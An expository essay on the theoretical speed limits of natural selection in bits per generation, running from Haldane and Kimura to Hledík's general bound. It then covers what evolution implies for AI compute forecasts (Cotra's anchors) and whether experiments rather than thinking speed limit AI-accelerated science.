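In 1957, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a limit on the speed of selection based on deaths rather than bits. A useful mutation can take over a population only if organisms without it leave fewer descendants, and a species that loses too many of its young in every generation dies out.

*Haldane's Dilemma* (Nelson, 2015) gives the example of a population of 1,000 in which one individual has a useful mutation and the others leave 1% fewer offspring. Selection removes about 10 individuals in the first generation. By the time everyone has the mutation, selection has removed about 6,900, or 6.9 times the population. A more useful mutation causes more deaths per generation but takes over in fewer generations, so the total stays about the same. The total depends mainly on how rare the mutation was at the start (6.9 is the natural logarithm of 1,000).

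Mammals have two copies of most genes, which can hide a mutation's benefit while the mutation is rare. Haldane estimated that for one gene variant to replace another in such species, selection must typically remove a total of 30 times the population over many generations. If selection can remove 10% of each generation, one replacement takes 300 generations. Humans and chimpanzees have had at most 500,000 generations since their lineages separated, which allows about 3,300 useful replacements in the two lineages together. But their genomes differ at about 30 million sites. Motoo Kimura's neutral theory explains the gap by proposing that most such differences spread by chance, and Nelson says that Haldane's limit on the rate of replacement was Kimura's main reason for proposing it.

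Replacing a gene may require fewer deaths than Haldane thought. Kimura and Crow's *Natural selection and gene substitution* reports the mathematician William Feller's objection that Haldane had neglected how a replacement changes the population. The limit is also much weaker if selection can act on many genes at once. Nelson doubts that it can, using an argument from the biologist George Williams. Suppose useful mutations are spreading at 10,000 genes, and lacking any one of them reduces an individual's number of offspring by 1%. If the average individual lacks 1,000 of them, an individual with all 10,000 would have to leave over 23,000 times as many offspring as the average individual, which no mammal can do.

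But such an individual will probably never exist. If the genes are independent, the number of missing mutations has a standard deviation of only about 30. About one individual in 700 lacks 910 or fewer of the mutations, and that individual would leave about 2.5 times as many offspring as the average. A mammal can have that many offspring, so selection can favour thousands of mutations at the same time.

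### The limit of one bit per generation

Kimura (1960), in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, converted Haldane's cost into bits:

$$H = \frac{L_e}{\ln 2} \approx 1.44\,L_e$$

Here $H$ is the information gained per generation and $L_e$ is the fitness a population loses per generation as its genes are replaced. Using Haldane's rate of one replacement per 300 generations, Kimura estimated $L_e$ at 0.199, which gives 0.29 bits per generation. He concluded that animals had gained about 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period.

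*Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (Kimura, 1961) defines information by how improbable a result would be by chance. A mutation with no effect on fitness that starts as one copy among 1,024 has a 1 in 1,024 chance of taking over. If selection makes a mutation with the same start certain to take over, that counts as 10 bits, even though the DNA site it occupies can store only 2. Kimura's total is therefore better read as a measure of how much selection took place than of how much information genomes have kept.

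Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates his 1995 limit on how fast a species can gain information through natural selection. He counts information in an organism's traits instead of its DNA. A species in which half the individuals have blue eyes and half have brown gains 1 bit if all of them come to have blue eyes. If each pair has $n$ offspring on average, the species can gain at most about $\log_2(n/2)$ bits per generation over the long term, which is 1 bit for four offspring and 3 bits for 16. This limit covers all traits together, so a single part of the body typically gains a small fraction of a bit per generation.

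Worden imagines a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify. It evolves in ten stages of 4 bits, each of which raises fitness by 2%. By chance, about one individual in 16 already has the right version of a 4-bit stage. With a 2% advantage, that version takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population. Ten stages in a row take about 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation.

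The result depends on the stages happening one after another. If each improvement were useful without the others, all ten could spread together in about 130 generations, and the rate would be 0.3 bits per generation. If more such improvements spread at once, the rate could exceed 1 bit per generation.

### What sexual reproduction changes

The physicist David MacKay showed in 1999 how large this effect could be. His model, as Worden describes it, treats a genome as a row of $G$ sites, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is its number of good sites. In each generation the population doubles and the less fit half dies. The population gains up to about one bit per generation with mutation alone, and on the order of $\sqrt{G}$ bits with recombination, the mixing of two parents' genes in sexual reproduction.

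In a large population with $G = 10{,}000$ and random genomes, the average individual has 5,000 good sites, with a standard deviation of 50. The fitter half averages about 5,040, so killing the other half raises the average by about 40. Without recombination, the survivors' offspring are nearly copies of their parents, and selection soon removes the differences between them. Recombination keeps producing new genomes, some with more good sites than either parent, so the next round of selection can raise the average by a similar amount.

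By the measure Hledík and colleagues use, 40 more good sites add about half a bit of information to the whole genome, not 40 bits. Nobody could tell from the result which sites had improved, and the chance that any given site is good has risen only from 50% to 50.4%. The same change in probability adds more information once selection has made the sites less random. After about 30 generations, 60% of the sites are good, which amounts to 290 bits, whereas a limit of one bit per generation would have allowed about 30.

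Worden replies that MacKay's assumption of additive fitness is too unrealistic to apply to any living species. Whether a protein works depends on how its whole chain folds, so its parts don't contribute separately. Many processes in a cell are chains of chemical reactions that fail if any one reaction fails. Worden therefore thinks fitness is more like a product than a sum, since a single zero makes a product zero. He also objects that MacKay never properly defined the information he was counting.

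Multiplicative fitness effects alone don't restore the old limit. If each good site multiplies fitness by 1.01 instead of adding a fixed amount, the individuals with the most good sites are still the fittest, so the same half survives. Worden's objection is stronger when a change is useless or harmful without several others, because recombination can then break up good combinations as well as create them.

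MacKay claimed only that fitness is roughly additive for small changes to an existing genome. Even Nelson, who defends Haldane's limit, thinks most inherited variation in mammals' fitness comes from largely independent differences. MacKay's model therefore seems reasonable for gradual changes in traits that depend on many genes, but not for a new organ whose parts work only together.

### Yudkowsky's 25 megabytes

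A species needs selection to keep information as well as to gain it, because copying errors steadily damage its DNA. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Yudkowsky tried to calculate how much information selection could maintain in a mammal's genome.

He started from the principle that each new harmful mutation leads to about one death (or one failure to reproduce) on average, which biologists call "one mutation, one death". A mutation that kills every carrier disappears after one death, while one that kills one carrier in 10,000 can spread to about 10,000 individuals before it causes a death.

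Mammals make about one copying error per 100 million bases in each generation. A genome with $10^8$ bases that matter therefore gets about

$$10^8 \times 10^{-8} = 1$$

harmful mutation each time it is copied. Yudkowsky assumed that mammals have about one bit of selection per generation, and that this is roughly enough to remove one mutation per genome. At 2 bits per base, $10^8$ bases store 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes. The other 97% of the human genome would have to be junk.

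To check this, Yudkowsky simulated a population in which each pair of parents had four children and the fitter half of the children survived. The results didn't match his calculation. The programmer Wei Dai rewrote the simulation and found that the amount of information a population could maintain was proportional to $1/\mu^2$, where $\mu$ is the mutation rate per base, rather than to $1/\mu$, as Yudkowsky's argument implied. Halving the mutation rate therefore quadrupled the amount instead of doubling it.

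The error, as a summary on LessWrong explains, was to overlook that a single death can remove many mutations, even if each mutation causes one death. This is because the individuals that die tend to have more mutations than average. Suppose the average individual has 10,000 harmful mutations, scattered independently through the population. The standard deviation is then about 100, and the half with the fewest mutations has about 80 fewer per individual than average. If the other half dies, that can offset about 80 new mutations per individual in each generation, not just one.

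If the mutation rate halves and the genome becomes four times as long, each individual gets twice as many new mutations. Each individual also carries four times as many mutations in total, which doubles the standard deviation of that number across the population. Selection then removes twice as many mutations per generation, so it still balances the new ones, consistent with the inverse-square rule.

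At a mutation rate of $10^{-8}$, $1/\mu^2$ is $10^{16}$, over three million times the number of bases in the human genome. This figure is very optimistic because it assumes that the least fit half always dies, whereas real animals also die in accidents unrelated to their genes. Even so, it was enough to undermine the 25-megabyte calculation.

Yudkowsky accepted that his calculation had failed, but still thought a limit existed and that most human DNA was junk. He pointed out that people have only about 25,000 protein-coding genes. That many genes would fit easily within 25 megabytes, but their number is weak evidence for the limit. Most of the human DNA that evolution has conserved doesn't code for proteins, as Hledík notes in *Genetic information and biological optimization* (2024).

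### A general bound

Hledík and colleagues prove a bound that covers both sexual and asexual populations and doesn't require additive fitness:

$$\Delta D \le k\,N\,\langle C \rangle$$

The left side, $\Delta D$, is the information gained in one generation, measured by how far selection has shifted the make-up of the whole population from what chance would produce. Information measured this way is never less than the information in a typical genome or in its traits, so the total gained over many generations is an upper limit on both. $N$ is the number of individuals, and $k$ is the number of parents that selection helps to choose for each offspring, which is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction.

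$C$ is the cost of selection, which measures how unequally individuals reproduce. The angle brackets mean an average over the states the population might be in. For a given population,

$$C = \sum_g x_g\, w_g \log_2 w_g$$

where $x_g$ is the share of individuals with genome $g$, and $w_g$ is their expected number of offspring divided by the population's average. If half the individuals leave no offspring and the rest leave twice the average, $C$ is 1 bit. If only 2% leave none and the rest reproduce equally, $C$ is about 0.03 bits. If everyone has the same expected number of offspring, $C$ is zero and selection adds no information.

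When the differences are small, $C$ is proportional to the variance in fitness. *Information geometry 16* uses a different measure of speed and gives a related result, that the square of the rate at which a population learns equals the variance in its fitness.

The bound grows with the population because each new generation involves $kN$ choices of a parent. Selection shifts the odds of each choice by $C$ bits, so together they can carry up to $kNC$ bits. When half the offspring die, Kimura's and Worden's formulas allow about 1 bit, while the new bound allows up to 20,000 bits in a sexual population of 10,000.

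A population gets close to the bound only when selection on each site is weak. Suppose one individual among 1,024 has a mutation, and a breeder ensures that it takes over in one generation by letting only that individual reproduce. The cost and the gain are both 10 bits, so each bit of cost yields one bit of information, as the older limits implied. Very weak selection can yield up to $N$ bits per bit of cost. Strong selection is less efficient because much of its effect is to make the mutation spread faster, which has no value once the mutation has taken over.

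Weak selection is also more efficient at maintaining information. A site with two possible letters can store at most 1 bit, so once selection has made the better letter nearly certain, stronger selection adds hardly any information. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 such sites, where each good letter raised fitness by 1%. Selection stored 0.088 bits per site, or 88 bits in total, using an average of 0.0012 bits of selection per generation. By their formulas, storing the same 88 bits through strong selection on fewer sites would take about fifty times as much.

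The formulas also show where Yudkowsky's calculation applies. Under strong selection, a population can maintain about $\ln 2/\mu$ bits for each bit of cost per generation. At a mutation rate of $10^{-8}$, that is 69 million bits, within a factor of three of his figure. Under weak selection with recombination, it can maintain up to

$$\frac{N}{\mu\,(1+4N\mu)}$$

bits for each bit of cost. With $N = 10{,}000$, this is about a trillion. Even a cost of 0.01 bits per generation could then maintain 10 billion bits, more than the human genome has room for. When $N\mu$ is large, the formula becomes $1/(4\mu^2)$, the same inverse-square pattern that Dai found.

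In an example from Hledík and colleagues, with a population of 10,000 and a cost of 0.03 bits, the bound would let selection accumulate 600 million bits in a million generations, a tenth of the human genome's capacity. They don't think this happened, because some selection was probably strong, and changes in the environment could have reversed earlier gains. Mutation also may not supply enough useful variants to reach the bound. The bound removes the mathematical argument for a limit of one bit per generation, but it doesn't show that any species has evolved much faster than that.

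### Why the store stayed small

Even slow gains would add up to more than a genome can hold if selection kept all of them. For most of the past four billion years, our ancestors were single cells. If they had reproduced once a day for all four billion years, there would have been about 1.5 trillion generations. At Kimura's 0.29 bits per generation, they would have gained about 420 billion bits, seventy times the human genome's capacity.

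Mutation is one reason this didn't happen. At the mammalian rate, a gene of 1,000 bases gets a copying error about once every 100,000 generations in any one line of descent. If the gene is no longer useful, selection doesn't remove the errors, so they accumulate. Even a useful gene needs constant selection to stay intact. In simulations by Hledík and colleagues, populations eventually reached a balance in which selection continued but added no information, because it only repaired the damage from mutation.

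A useful mutation can also disappear by chance, especially in a small population, if its few carriers happen to leave no offspring. Kimura argued in *Limitations of Darwinian selection in a finite population* (1995) that random changes in gene frequencies can cancel out positive selection if the population is small enough.

A genome can also store only a limited amount of information. Suppose a site holds an A that suits a cold climate, and selection replaces it with a G when the climate warms. The site stores 2 bits both before and after the change, even though selection has acted on it again. Over millions of years of changing climates, diseases and predators, selection can rewrite the same sites many times without increasing the total information stored.

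A longer genome can hold more information, but the extra DNA isn't necessarily useful. Hledík points out that genome size doesn't match species' apparent complexity, which was an early reason for thinking that much DNA is junk. More useful DNA also means more harmful mutations for selection to remove. This is a particular problem for organisms that don't recombine their genes, which can maintain only about $\ln(N)/\mu$ bits however strong selection is.

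The amount of information the human genome stores is uncertain. Hledík and colleagues cite evidence that detectable selection affects less than 15% of the genome. At 2 bits per site, that is at most 900 million bits, or about 112 megabytes. The true amount in those regions is probably lower, since different DNA sequences can often do the same job. But the rest of the genome might also store a considerable amount, spread over many sites where selection is too weak to detect.

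Species mostly don't share the information they gain. Within a sexual species, useful mutations that arise in different individuals can end up together in one descendant, but this can't happen between species that no longer interbreed. Bacteria pass genes between species, and our cells contain the remains of bacteria that our distant ancestors absorbed, but a mammal can't inherit what beetles or oak trees have gained since their lineages separated from its own. All living species together therefore store far more information than any one genome does, though much of it is duplicated, because related species share old genes and separate lineages have sometimes evolved similar solutions. When a species dies out, the information found only in its genome is lost.

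## What four billion years of evolution imply for AI

Natural selection is the only known process that has produced human intelligence without a designer. People have drawn opposite conclusions about AI from this history. If intelligence took four billion years of trial and error, a machine that learns from its surroundings might need a similar amount of trial and error. But if most of the genetic information came early and most of the intelligence late, a little extra information might bring large gains. The same history also gives a rough estimate of how much computation would be enough to build an AI.

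### Whether a machine must pay the same price

The pessimistic argument has two premises: that evolution needed an enormous amount of selection to produce human intelligence, and that a machine that learns from its surroundings has to solve the same problem. The amount of selection is hard to dispute. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites a rough estimate by Eric Baum that between $10^{30}$ and $10^{40}$ creatures have lived on Earth.

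It is much less clear that the problem is the same, because most of that selection had nothing to do with intelligence, whereas an engineer can select for problem-solving directly. About $5 \times 10^{30}$ bacteria and similar cells are alive today, but only about $10^{19}$ insects and fewer than $10^{10}$ people. Much early selection went into the chemistry that gives cells their energy, while computers are simply supplied with electricity. Later selection went partly into contests between immune systems and parasites. Selection also often worked against intelligence, since a larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and in a very dangerous environment few animals live long enough to benefit from learning.

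Natural selection also extracts very little information from each life. A mouse may make millions of observations before a hawk catches it, but neither those observations nor the mistake that killed it are recorded in its genes. Suppose a machine has 1,000 switches, half of them set wrongly, and its score is the number set correctly. Flipping switches at random, and keeping each flip that raises the score, takes about 6,800 trials on average to set them all correctly. If each trial also revealed which switches were wrong, one would be enough. Neural network training is closer to the second case, because it calculates for every weight whether raising or lowering it would have reduced the error.

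Another objection is that evolution's result is small, since the human genome can hold at most 750 megabytes. That makes the result easy to copy, but it doesn't show that it was easy to find. Guessing a 40-bit password, for example, takes about 550 billion attempts on average.

A language model also starts from human culture. Its training text records what billions of people learned with brains that evolution had built, so the model doesn't have to repeat that evolution. The pessimistic argument is therefore stronger for a system without pretraining, such as the one Ineffable Intelligence plans to build.

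Even with this inheritance, AI models have needed far more experience than a person. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) calculated that a person would take about 100 lifetimes to read the 300 billion tokens used to train OpenAI's GPT-3, and that AlphaStar practised StarCraft II for 10,000 lifetimes. This suggests that a learner without a brain prepared by evolution needs more experience, but nowhere near $10^{30}$ lives' worth.

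### Goetz's increasing returns

Phil Goetz drew an optimistic conclusion in *Information theory and FOOM*. Proteins consist of modules called *domains*, and a typical new gene recombines old domains in a new order. Goetz estimated that about 64% of all known domains, and 84% of those found in eukaryotes, evolved before eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, split from bacteria about 2 billion years ago. He believed that almost all the information in a genome is in the sequences of its domains. If so, evolution produced most of its information while all life was still single-celled, and nearly all of its intelligence afterwards. He wrote that half the information in human DNA would build a bacterium at best, while 95–99% would build a chimpanzee.

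He expressed this with two functions of time $t$:

$$\text{information: } i = \log t \qquad\qquad \text{intelligence: } e^{t} = e^{e^{i}}$$

Goetz called these assumptions irresponsible, and they give no prediction until someone chooses a unit of time. Between 2 and 4 billion years, intelligence rises about sevenfold if $t$ is in billions of years, and by a factor of about $10^{868}$ if $t$ is in millions. No existing measurement of intelligence across species could show which unit is right.

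Goetz saw the reverse pattern in science. The numbers of scientists and journals double every 10 to 15 years, but he thought the number of important discoveries had doubled only every 50 to 100 years between 1600 and 1940. At those rates, a thousandfold increase in raw scientific output brings only two to eight times as much important knowledge.

Goetz's prediction of vast gains for AI depends on his analogy between genes and knowledge, which he considered the weak point. The analogy fails because evolution tested each late addition to a genome on living organisms, so its increasing returns came with continuing input from the environment. Goetz used those returns to estimate what an AI could infer with no new input.

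Commenters questioned whether Goetz was counting the right bits. One thought that much of the information about how to survive lies in which proteins a genome contains and when cells make them. He replied that regulatory DNA is a small and repetitive fraction of the genome. But most of the human DNA that evolution has conserved doesn't code for proteins, as Hledík notes, so counting domains probably misses much of what evolution added later. Another commenter argued that biologists are more likely to have discovered widespread domains than rare ones, and that genes passing between species make domains look older than they are.

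The writer gwern, also commenting on *Information theory and FOOM*, saw diminishing returns in intelligence itself. If a little genetic information could raise it sharply, single mutations should sometimes have large effects on people's intelligence, but geneticists had instead found signs of hundreds or thousands of variants that each make a tiny difference. This is good evidence against a single genetic change that sharply raises intelligence. It is weaker evidence against Goetz's broader claim, because a thousand variants with two versions each store at most 1,000 bits, and their combined effect could still be large.

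Goetz also conceded that more complex animals become more intelligent partly by extracting more information from their environment. In his comparison, he therefore credits the genome with ability that came partly from learning. Human culture makes this problem worse, since a person raised without language or teaching would be much less capable with the same genes.

The comparison with chimpanzees does support a modest version of his claim. The 30 million or so sites where human and chimpanzee genomes differ can hold at most 60 million bits, or 7.5 megabytes, and most of those differences probably have no effect. So a few megabytes of genetic change, together with culture, were enough to turn an ape into a species that does physics. Small additions to an elaborate system that already works can evidently matter a great deal, but we can't infer from this how much a larger library of facts would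 add.

### The evolution anchor

A more careful use of evolutionary history is to estimate how much computation it involved. Cotra asked how much computation it would take, with 2020 methods, to train a *transformative* model, one that could raise economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. She compared the answer with several biological quantities, which she called anchors. The largest, the *evolution anchor*, is the total computation in all animal brains since the first neurons.

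She put the time since the first neurons at about 600 million years, or roughly $10^{16}$ seconds. For most of that time, she assumed, a typical ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm that performs perhaps 10,000 operations per second, and about $10^{21}$ such animals were alive at once. Multiplying these gives

$$10^{16}\ \text{s} \times 10^{21}\ \text{animals} \times 10^{4}\ \text{FLOP/s per animal} = 10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}$$

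Including human brains hardly changes the result. By her estimate, 7 billion people together perform about $7 \times 10^{24}$ operations per second, slightly less than the worms' $10^{25}$, and there have been billions of people for only a tiny part of that history.

Cotra's distribution for the amount of computation required spans at least five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and extends further below $10^{41}$ than above it. Shulman and Bostrom assumed $10^{25}$ neurons over a billion years. That comes to $3 \times 10^{44}$ operations at 1,000 operations per neuron per second, or about $3 \times 10^{51}$ with the most detailed models of neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt got lower numbers in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, published as a draft, by calculating how much computation could run on all the energy the Earth receives from the Sun. The result is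 $6 \times 10^{40}$ at the human brain's efficiency and $2 \times 10^{40}$ at the whole body's. They call these upper bounds, but that depends on their assumption that the average organism was no more efficient than a human.

Cotra's total also leaves out the environment. Selection depends on food, weather and predators as well as brains, so a simulation would have to include some version of them. If the environment took as much computation as the brains, the total would only double. That budget would allow about $2 \times 10^{10}$ operations per second for each square metre of the Earth's surface, or only 10,000 for each worm. The first figure seems adequate for simple physics and the second doesn't, so whether the budget is enough depends on how much detail selection for intelligence requires, which nobody knows. Simulating every atom would be hopeless, but Shulman and Bostrom think an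 artificial world designed to reward reasoning would work better than a copy of nature.

Engineers could probably save much elsewhere. Natural populations are as large as their food supply allows, which may be far larger than an efficient search needs, and luck often decides which animals survive. Shulman and Bostrom say avoiding such waste could save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Cotra's evidence for large savings is AlphaStar, whose training used about $10^{23}$ operations. At $10^{25}$ per second, evolution performed that many operations in a hundredth of a second. If training were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals with neurons.

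For these reasons, Cotra gave only a 10% probability to the evolution anchor being the best guide to how much computation transformative AI would require, and another 10% to transformative AI requiring even more. She gave the remaining 80% to possibilities requiring less. She said she would not expect transformative AI this century if it required more computation than the evolution anchor.

### What happened to the forecast

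Cotra combined her anchors with estimates of how fast computation would become available, and forecast transformative AI in the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) judges this about twenty years too late. Transformative AI has not arrived, so that judgment is based on more recent forecasts. It shows that expectations have changed, but not that the original date was wrong.

According to the post, Cotra's main error was underestimating algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in training methods that achieve the same result with less computation. Cotra assumed gains of about 30% a year, based largely on one paper about image recognition, but later data from the research organisation Epoch AI indicated about 200%. Including growth in spending and hardware, the effective computation for training grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of 3.6.

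Small differences in an annual rate matter a lot over so long a distance. GPT-3 took about $10^{23}$ operations to train in 2020, so $10^{41}$ is 18 orders of magnitude further. Effective computation would take 32 years to cover that distance at 3.6 times a year, and about 17 at 10.7, if either rate lasted. (The post gives the evolution anchor as $10^{45}$, but Cotra's report has $10^{41}$.)

The forecast's problems are not evidence against the evolution anchor. According to the post, removing every anchor except the most plausible one, which is based on the size of the human brain, barely changes the forecast date, so Cotra's estimate of evolution's computation could be wrong by a factor of a thousand without anyone noticing.

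### Observers exist only where intelligence evolved

Even a perfect count of the computation evolution used might not show how much is needed to produce intelligence reliably. Shulman and Bostrom compare a universe where most planets with life develop human-level intelligence with one where only 1 in $10^{1000}$ does. In both, every civilisation that looks back at its own history finds that evolution succeeded. Because of this *observation selection effect*, we may be able to infer little about the odds from evolution's success on Earth.

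If intelligence evolves on only one planet in a million and failed attempts take as many operations as successful ones, then producing intelligence by rerunning evolution would take about $10^{47}$ operations on average, not $10^{41}$. The evolution anchor is therefore an upper estimate only if evolution on Earth wasn't extraordinarily lucky.

Philosophers disagree about what we can infer from our own existence about how easily intelligence evolves. Suppose a million planets have life, and two theories are equally likely. On the first, 100,000 of the planets develop intelligence, and on the second, only one does. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, observers should reason as if they were randomly chosen from some group, such as all intelligent beings. Under either theory, every member of that group comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so the odds stay even. The *self-indication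 assumption* adds that one's own existence favours theories with more observers. The first theory then becomes 100,000 times as likely as the second, if each planet with intelligence produces the same number of observers in our position.

The self-indication assumption would almost eliminate the problem, but it has the serious drawback of implying that anyone who gives any chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us should be certain of it. Those who reject the assumption have to look for evidence that remains informative despite the selection effect.

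Species outside our own line of descent can provide evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, because our existence does not guarantee that they will be clever. Octopuses use tools and have good memories, although their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants also developed impressive abilities separately. A crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to retrieve a bucket of food. So the evolution of tool use from simple nervous systems is probably not very unlikely. But all these animals inherited a nervous system from a common ancestor, and the evolution of that nervous system could have required extraordinary luck. Evolution also might not be able to build on octopus intelligence to reach the human level.

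The timing of our evolution is also evidence about how many unlikely steps intelligence required. Suppose it requires $n$ steps in a fixed order, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, the chance that the last has happened by the time a fraction $f$ of the habitable period has passed is about $f^n$. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may have 1.1 billion habitable years left, so $f$ is about 0.8. With 7 steps, 21% of these planets would have intelligence this early, but with 20 steps only about 1% would.

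Earth's history is therefore evidence against dozens of very unlikely steps, but not against a few, and even one could be unlikely enough to make intelligence extremely rare. The same model implies that probably at most one such step has occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. This and the abilities of crows and octopuses make it more likely that any such steps happened early. That is reassuring for AI developers if the early steps involved cells or planets, but less so if they involved neurons.

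### Evolution or a lifetime

Cotra's *lifetime anchor* bases its estimate of training computation on what a person's brain performs while growing up. A brain that performs $10^{15}$ operations per second for a billion seconds, about 32 years, performs $10^{24}$ in total. She thought machines would need about a thousand times more, and gave this anchor a probability of only 5%. Later models support her view that $10^{24}$ operations would not be enough. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model took about $7 \times 10^{23}$ operations, nearly as many as her estimate for a person, but the model couldn't do most of what an adult can.

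A newborn is a poor comparison for an untrained network because evolution has already shaped the newborn's brain. But the human genome is too small to specify each of the brain's connections individually, as the neuroscientist Anthony Zador pointed out in 2019. The brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons, so specifying where one connection leads takes about 37 bits. A list of $10^{14}$ connections would take $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ bits, over 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

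Learning need not supply all the rest, because many connections could follow simple, repeated rules, and the exact position of others might not matter. A foal can walk within hours of birth, which leaves little time to learn how. Zador concluded that genomes contain compact rules for wiring a brain, and that animals get many of their skills from those rules. On this view, a network trained from random weights has to learn much of what evolution built into animals, which would help explain why it needs so much data.

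Zador, Sergey Shuvaev and colleagues later tested whether such compression works in artificial networks. Their *genomic bottleneck* method uses a small network to generate the weights of a large one. The small network takes the labels of two neurons in the large network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Two layers of 1,000 neurons, for example, have a million connections between them. If each neuron has a 10-bit label, a small network with 20 inputs and 50 internal units can generate all million weights from about 1,100 of its own.

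The researchers compressed several standard networks by orders of magnitude, and the regenerated networks could perform nearly as well as fully trained ones before any further training. Compression also helped the networks learn new tasks on complex problems, but not on simple ones. A narrow bottleneck seems to keep general rules and discard details. The method still needed ordinary training to find out what to compress, so although it shows that a small genome can store useful skills, it doesn't show that finding such a genome takes little computation.

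In her related *genome anchor*, Cotra supposed that developers could search for compact rules instead of individual weights, so a model might need only as many adjustable parameters as the genome has bytes, about 750 million. She still assumed that each training example would last years, like a generation, and estimated that training would take about $3 \times 10^{33}$ operations, 30 million times fewer than the evolution anchor. She doubted that researchers could soon design such a model, because each parameter would have to control millions of times as much computation as in an ordinary network. She gave this anchor a probability of 10%.

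Pretraining has features of both evolution and individual learning, and one that neither has:

| | Natural selection | A person's learning | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An earlier genome | A brain shaped by genes | Usually random weights |
| Feedback | Number of offspring | What the senses detect | The correct next token |
| What successors can inherit | The genome | What others teach them | Every weight |

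Pretraining resembles evolution in that it starts without skills and produces a system that can then learn within a single task. For example, a language model can work out an unfamiliar game from the observations in its context. Pretraining also resembles human learning, because it uses detailed observations instead of survival alone. Developers can also copy the finished weights exactly, whereas a child inherits nothing stored in its parents' synapses. *Bio Anchors* reports that Yudkowsky likewise thinks the right comparison for training lies somewhere between evolution and a human childhood. This range is very wide, since Cotra's figures for the two are 17 orders of magnitude apart.

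Developers' search for better architectures and training methods resembles evolution more closely. They try variants, keep the ones that work and build the next models from them. But they can investigate why a variant failed before choosing the next one, and they can adopt a good idea from any competitor that publishes it, which separate species mostly can't do.

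## When experiments, not thought, set the pace

Nobody can work out from existing records whether a new drug will still be helping patients in five years, because the records are consistent with either outcome. Someone has to give the drug to patients and wait. If most of science is like this, a machine that thinks a hundred times faster than people might speed up science only a little.

### Kelly, Amodei and Narayanan

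In *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly argues against "thinkism", his name for the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was answering people who expected a superhuman AI to solve protein folding within hours, order custom proteins by post and have working nanotechnology within days. His main example is ageing. He argues that no intelligence could find out how cells age by reading every paper ever written, because the necessary experiments haven't been done. Those experiments take days, months or years because a cell's metabolism runs at its own speed. Similarly, he thinks physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly accepts that a superhuman AI would speed up science, but not that great discoveries would follow within a day or even a year.

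Protein folding has since become a partial counterexample. DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of building blocks. It learned from shapes that experimenters had spent decades measuring, so Kelly was right that the data had to come first. But once the data existed, computation could predict many shapes that nobody had measured. His claim about physicists is also too strong, since Einstein's calculation of Mercury's orbit used old measurements to provide new support for a theory. Kelly gives no evidence about how much the existing research on ageing already implies.

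Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agrees that experiments limit the pace but expects much faster progress than Kelly does. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he borrows an idea from economics. More pilots don't help an air force that has run out of planes, and more intelligence may not help if something else is in short supply. He lists five possible limits: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, unpredictability, the need for permission from people and their laws, and the laws of physics.

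Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guesses that they would make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He thinks over half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than lengthy experiments. He also thinks many discoveries could have come earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

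The CRISPR example is weaker evidence than it looks, because part of the delay was a wait for data. In 2005, researchers recognised that the DNA between CRISPR's repeats came from viruses, which they could do only once databases held enough viral DNA for comparison. The example is also chosen in hindsight, since this oddity led to gene editing while many others led nowhere.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), are more sceptical. In slides about their argument, Narayanan separates tasks by what limits human performance. The limit is computation in chess, knowledge in medical research, and something intrinsic to the task in writing. They argue that most tasks aren't like chess. In their newsletter of the same name, they add that many limits on the power of AI systems do and should lie outside those systems.

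More computation helps most with tasks like chess. But the share of tasks that resemble chess doesn't determine how fast a field can move, because some tasks matter far more than others. Mathematics is enough like chess that a machine has produced hundreds of claimed results without an experiment.

### How much waiting costs a fast thinker

The argument becomes clearer with numbers. Let $w$ be the share of a research cycle that consists of waiting for the outside world, such as for cells to grow. Suppose an AI does the rest of the work $s$ times as fast. If the cycle used to take one unit of time, the waiting still takes $w$ and the rest now takes $(1-w)/s$, so research speeds up by a factor of

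$$\frac{1}{w + \dfrac{1-w}{s}}$$

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, which describes programs that can run only partly in parallel. The table gives the overall speedup for an AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person, and the maximum speedup at any thinking speed, $1/w$.

| Share of waiting | Speed-up with $s = 100$ | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
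| 20% | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 50 | 100 |

Even a little waiting for experiments cancels most of the benefit of faster thinking. If waiting takes up 20% of a person's research cycle, a machine that thinks a million times as fast as a person would do hardly better than one that thinks a hundred times as fast. After the hundredfold speed-up, waiting takes up 96% of the shortened cycle, so only reducing the waiting can make it much faster.

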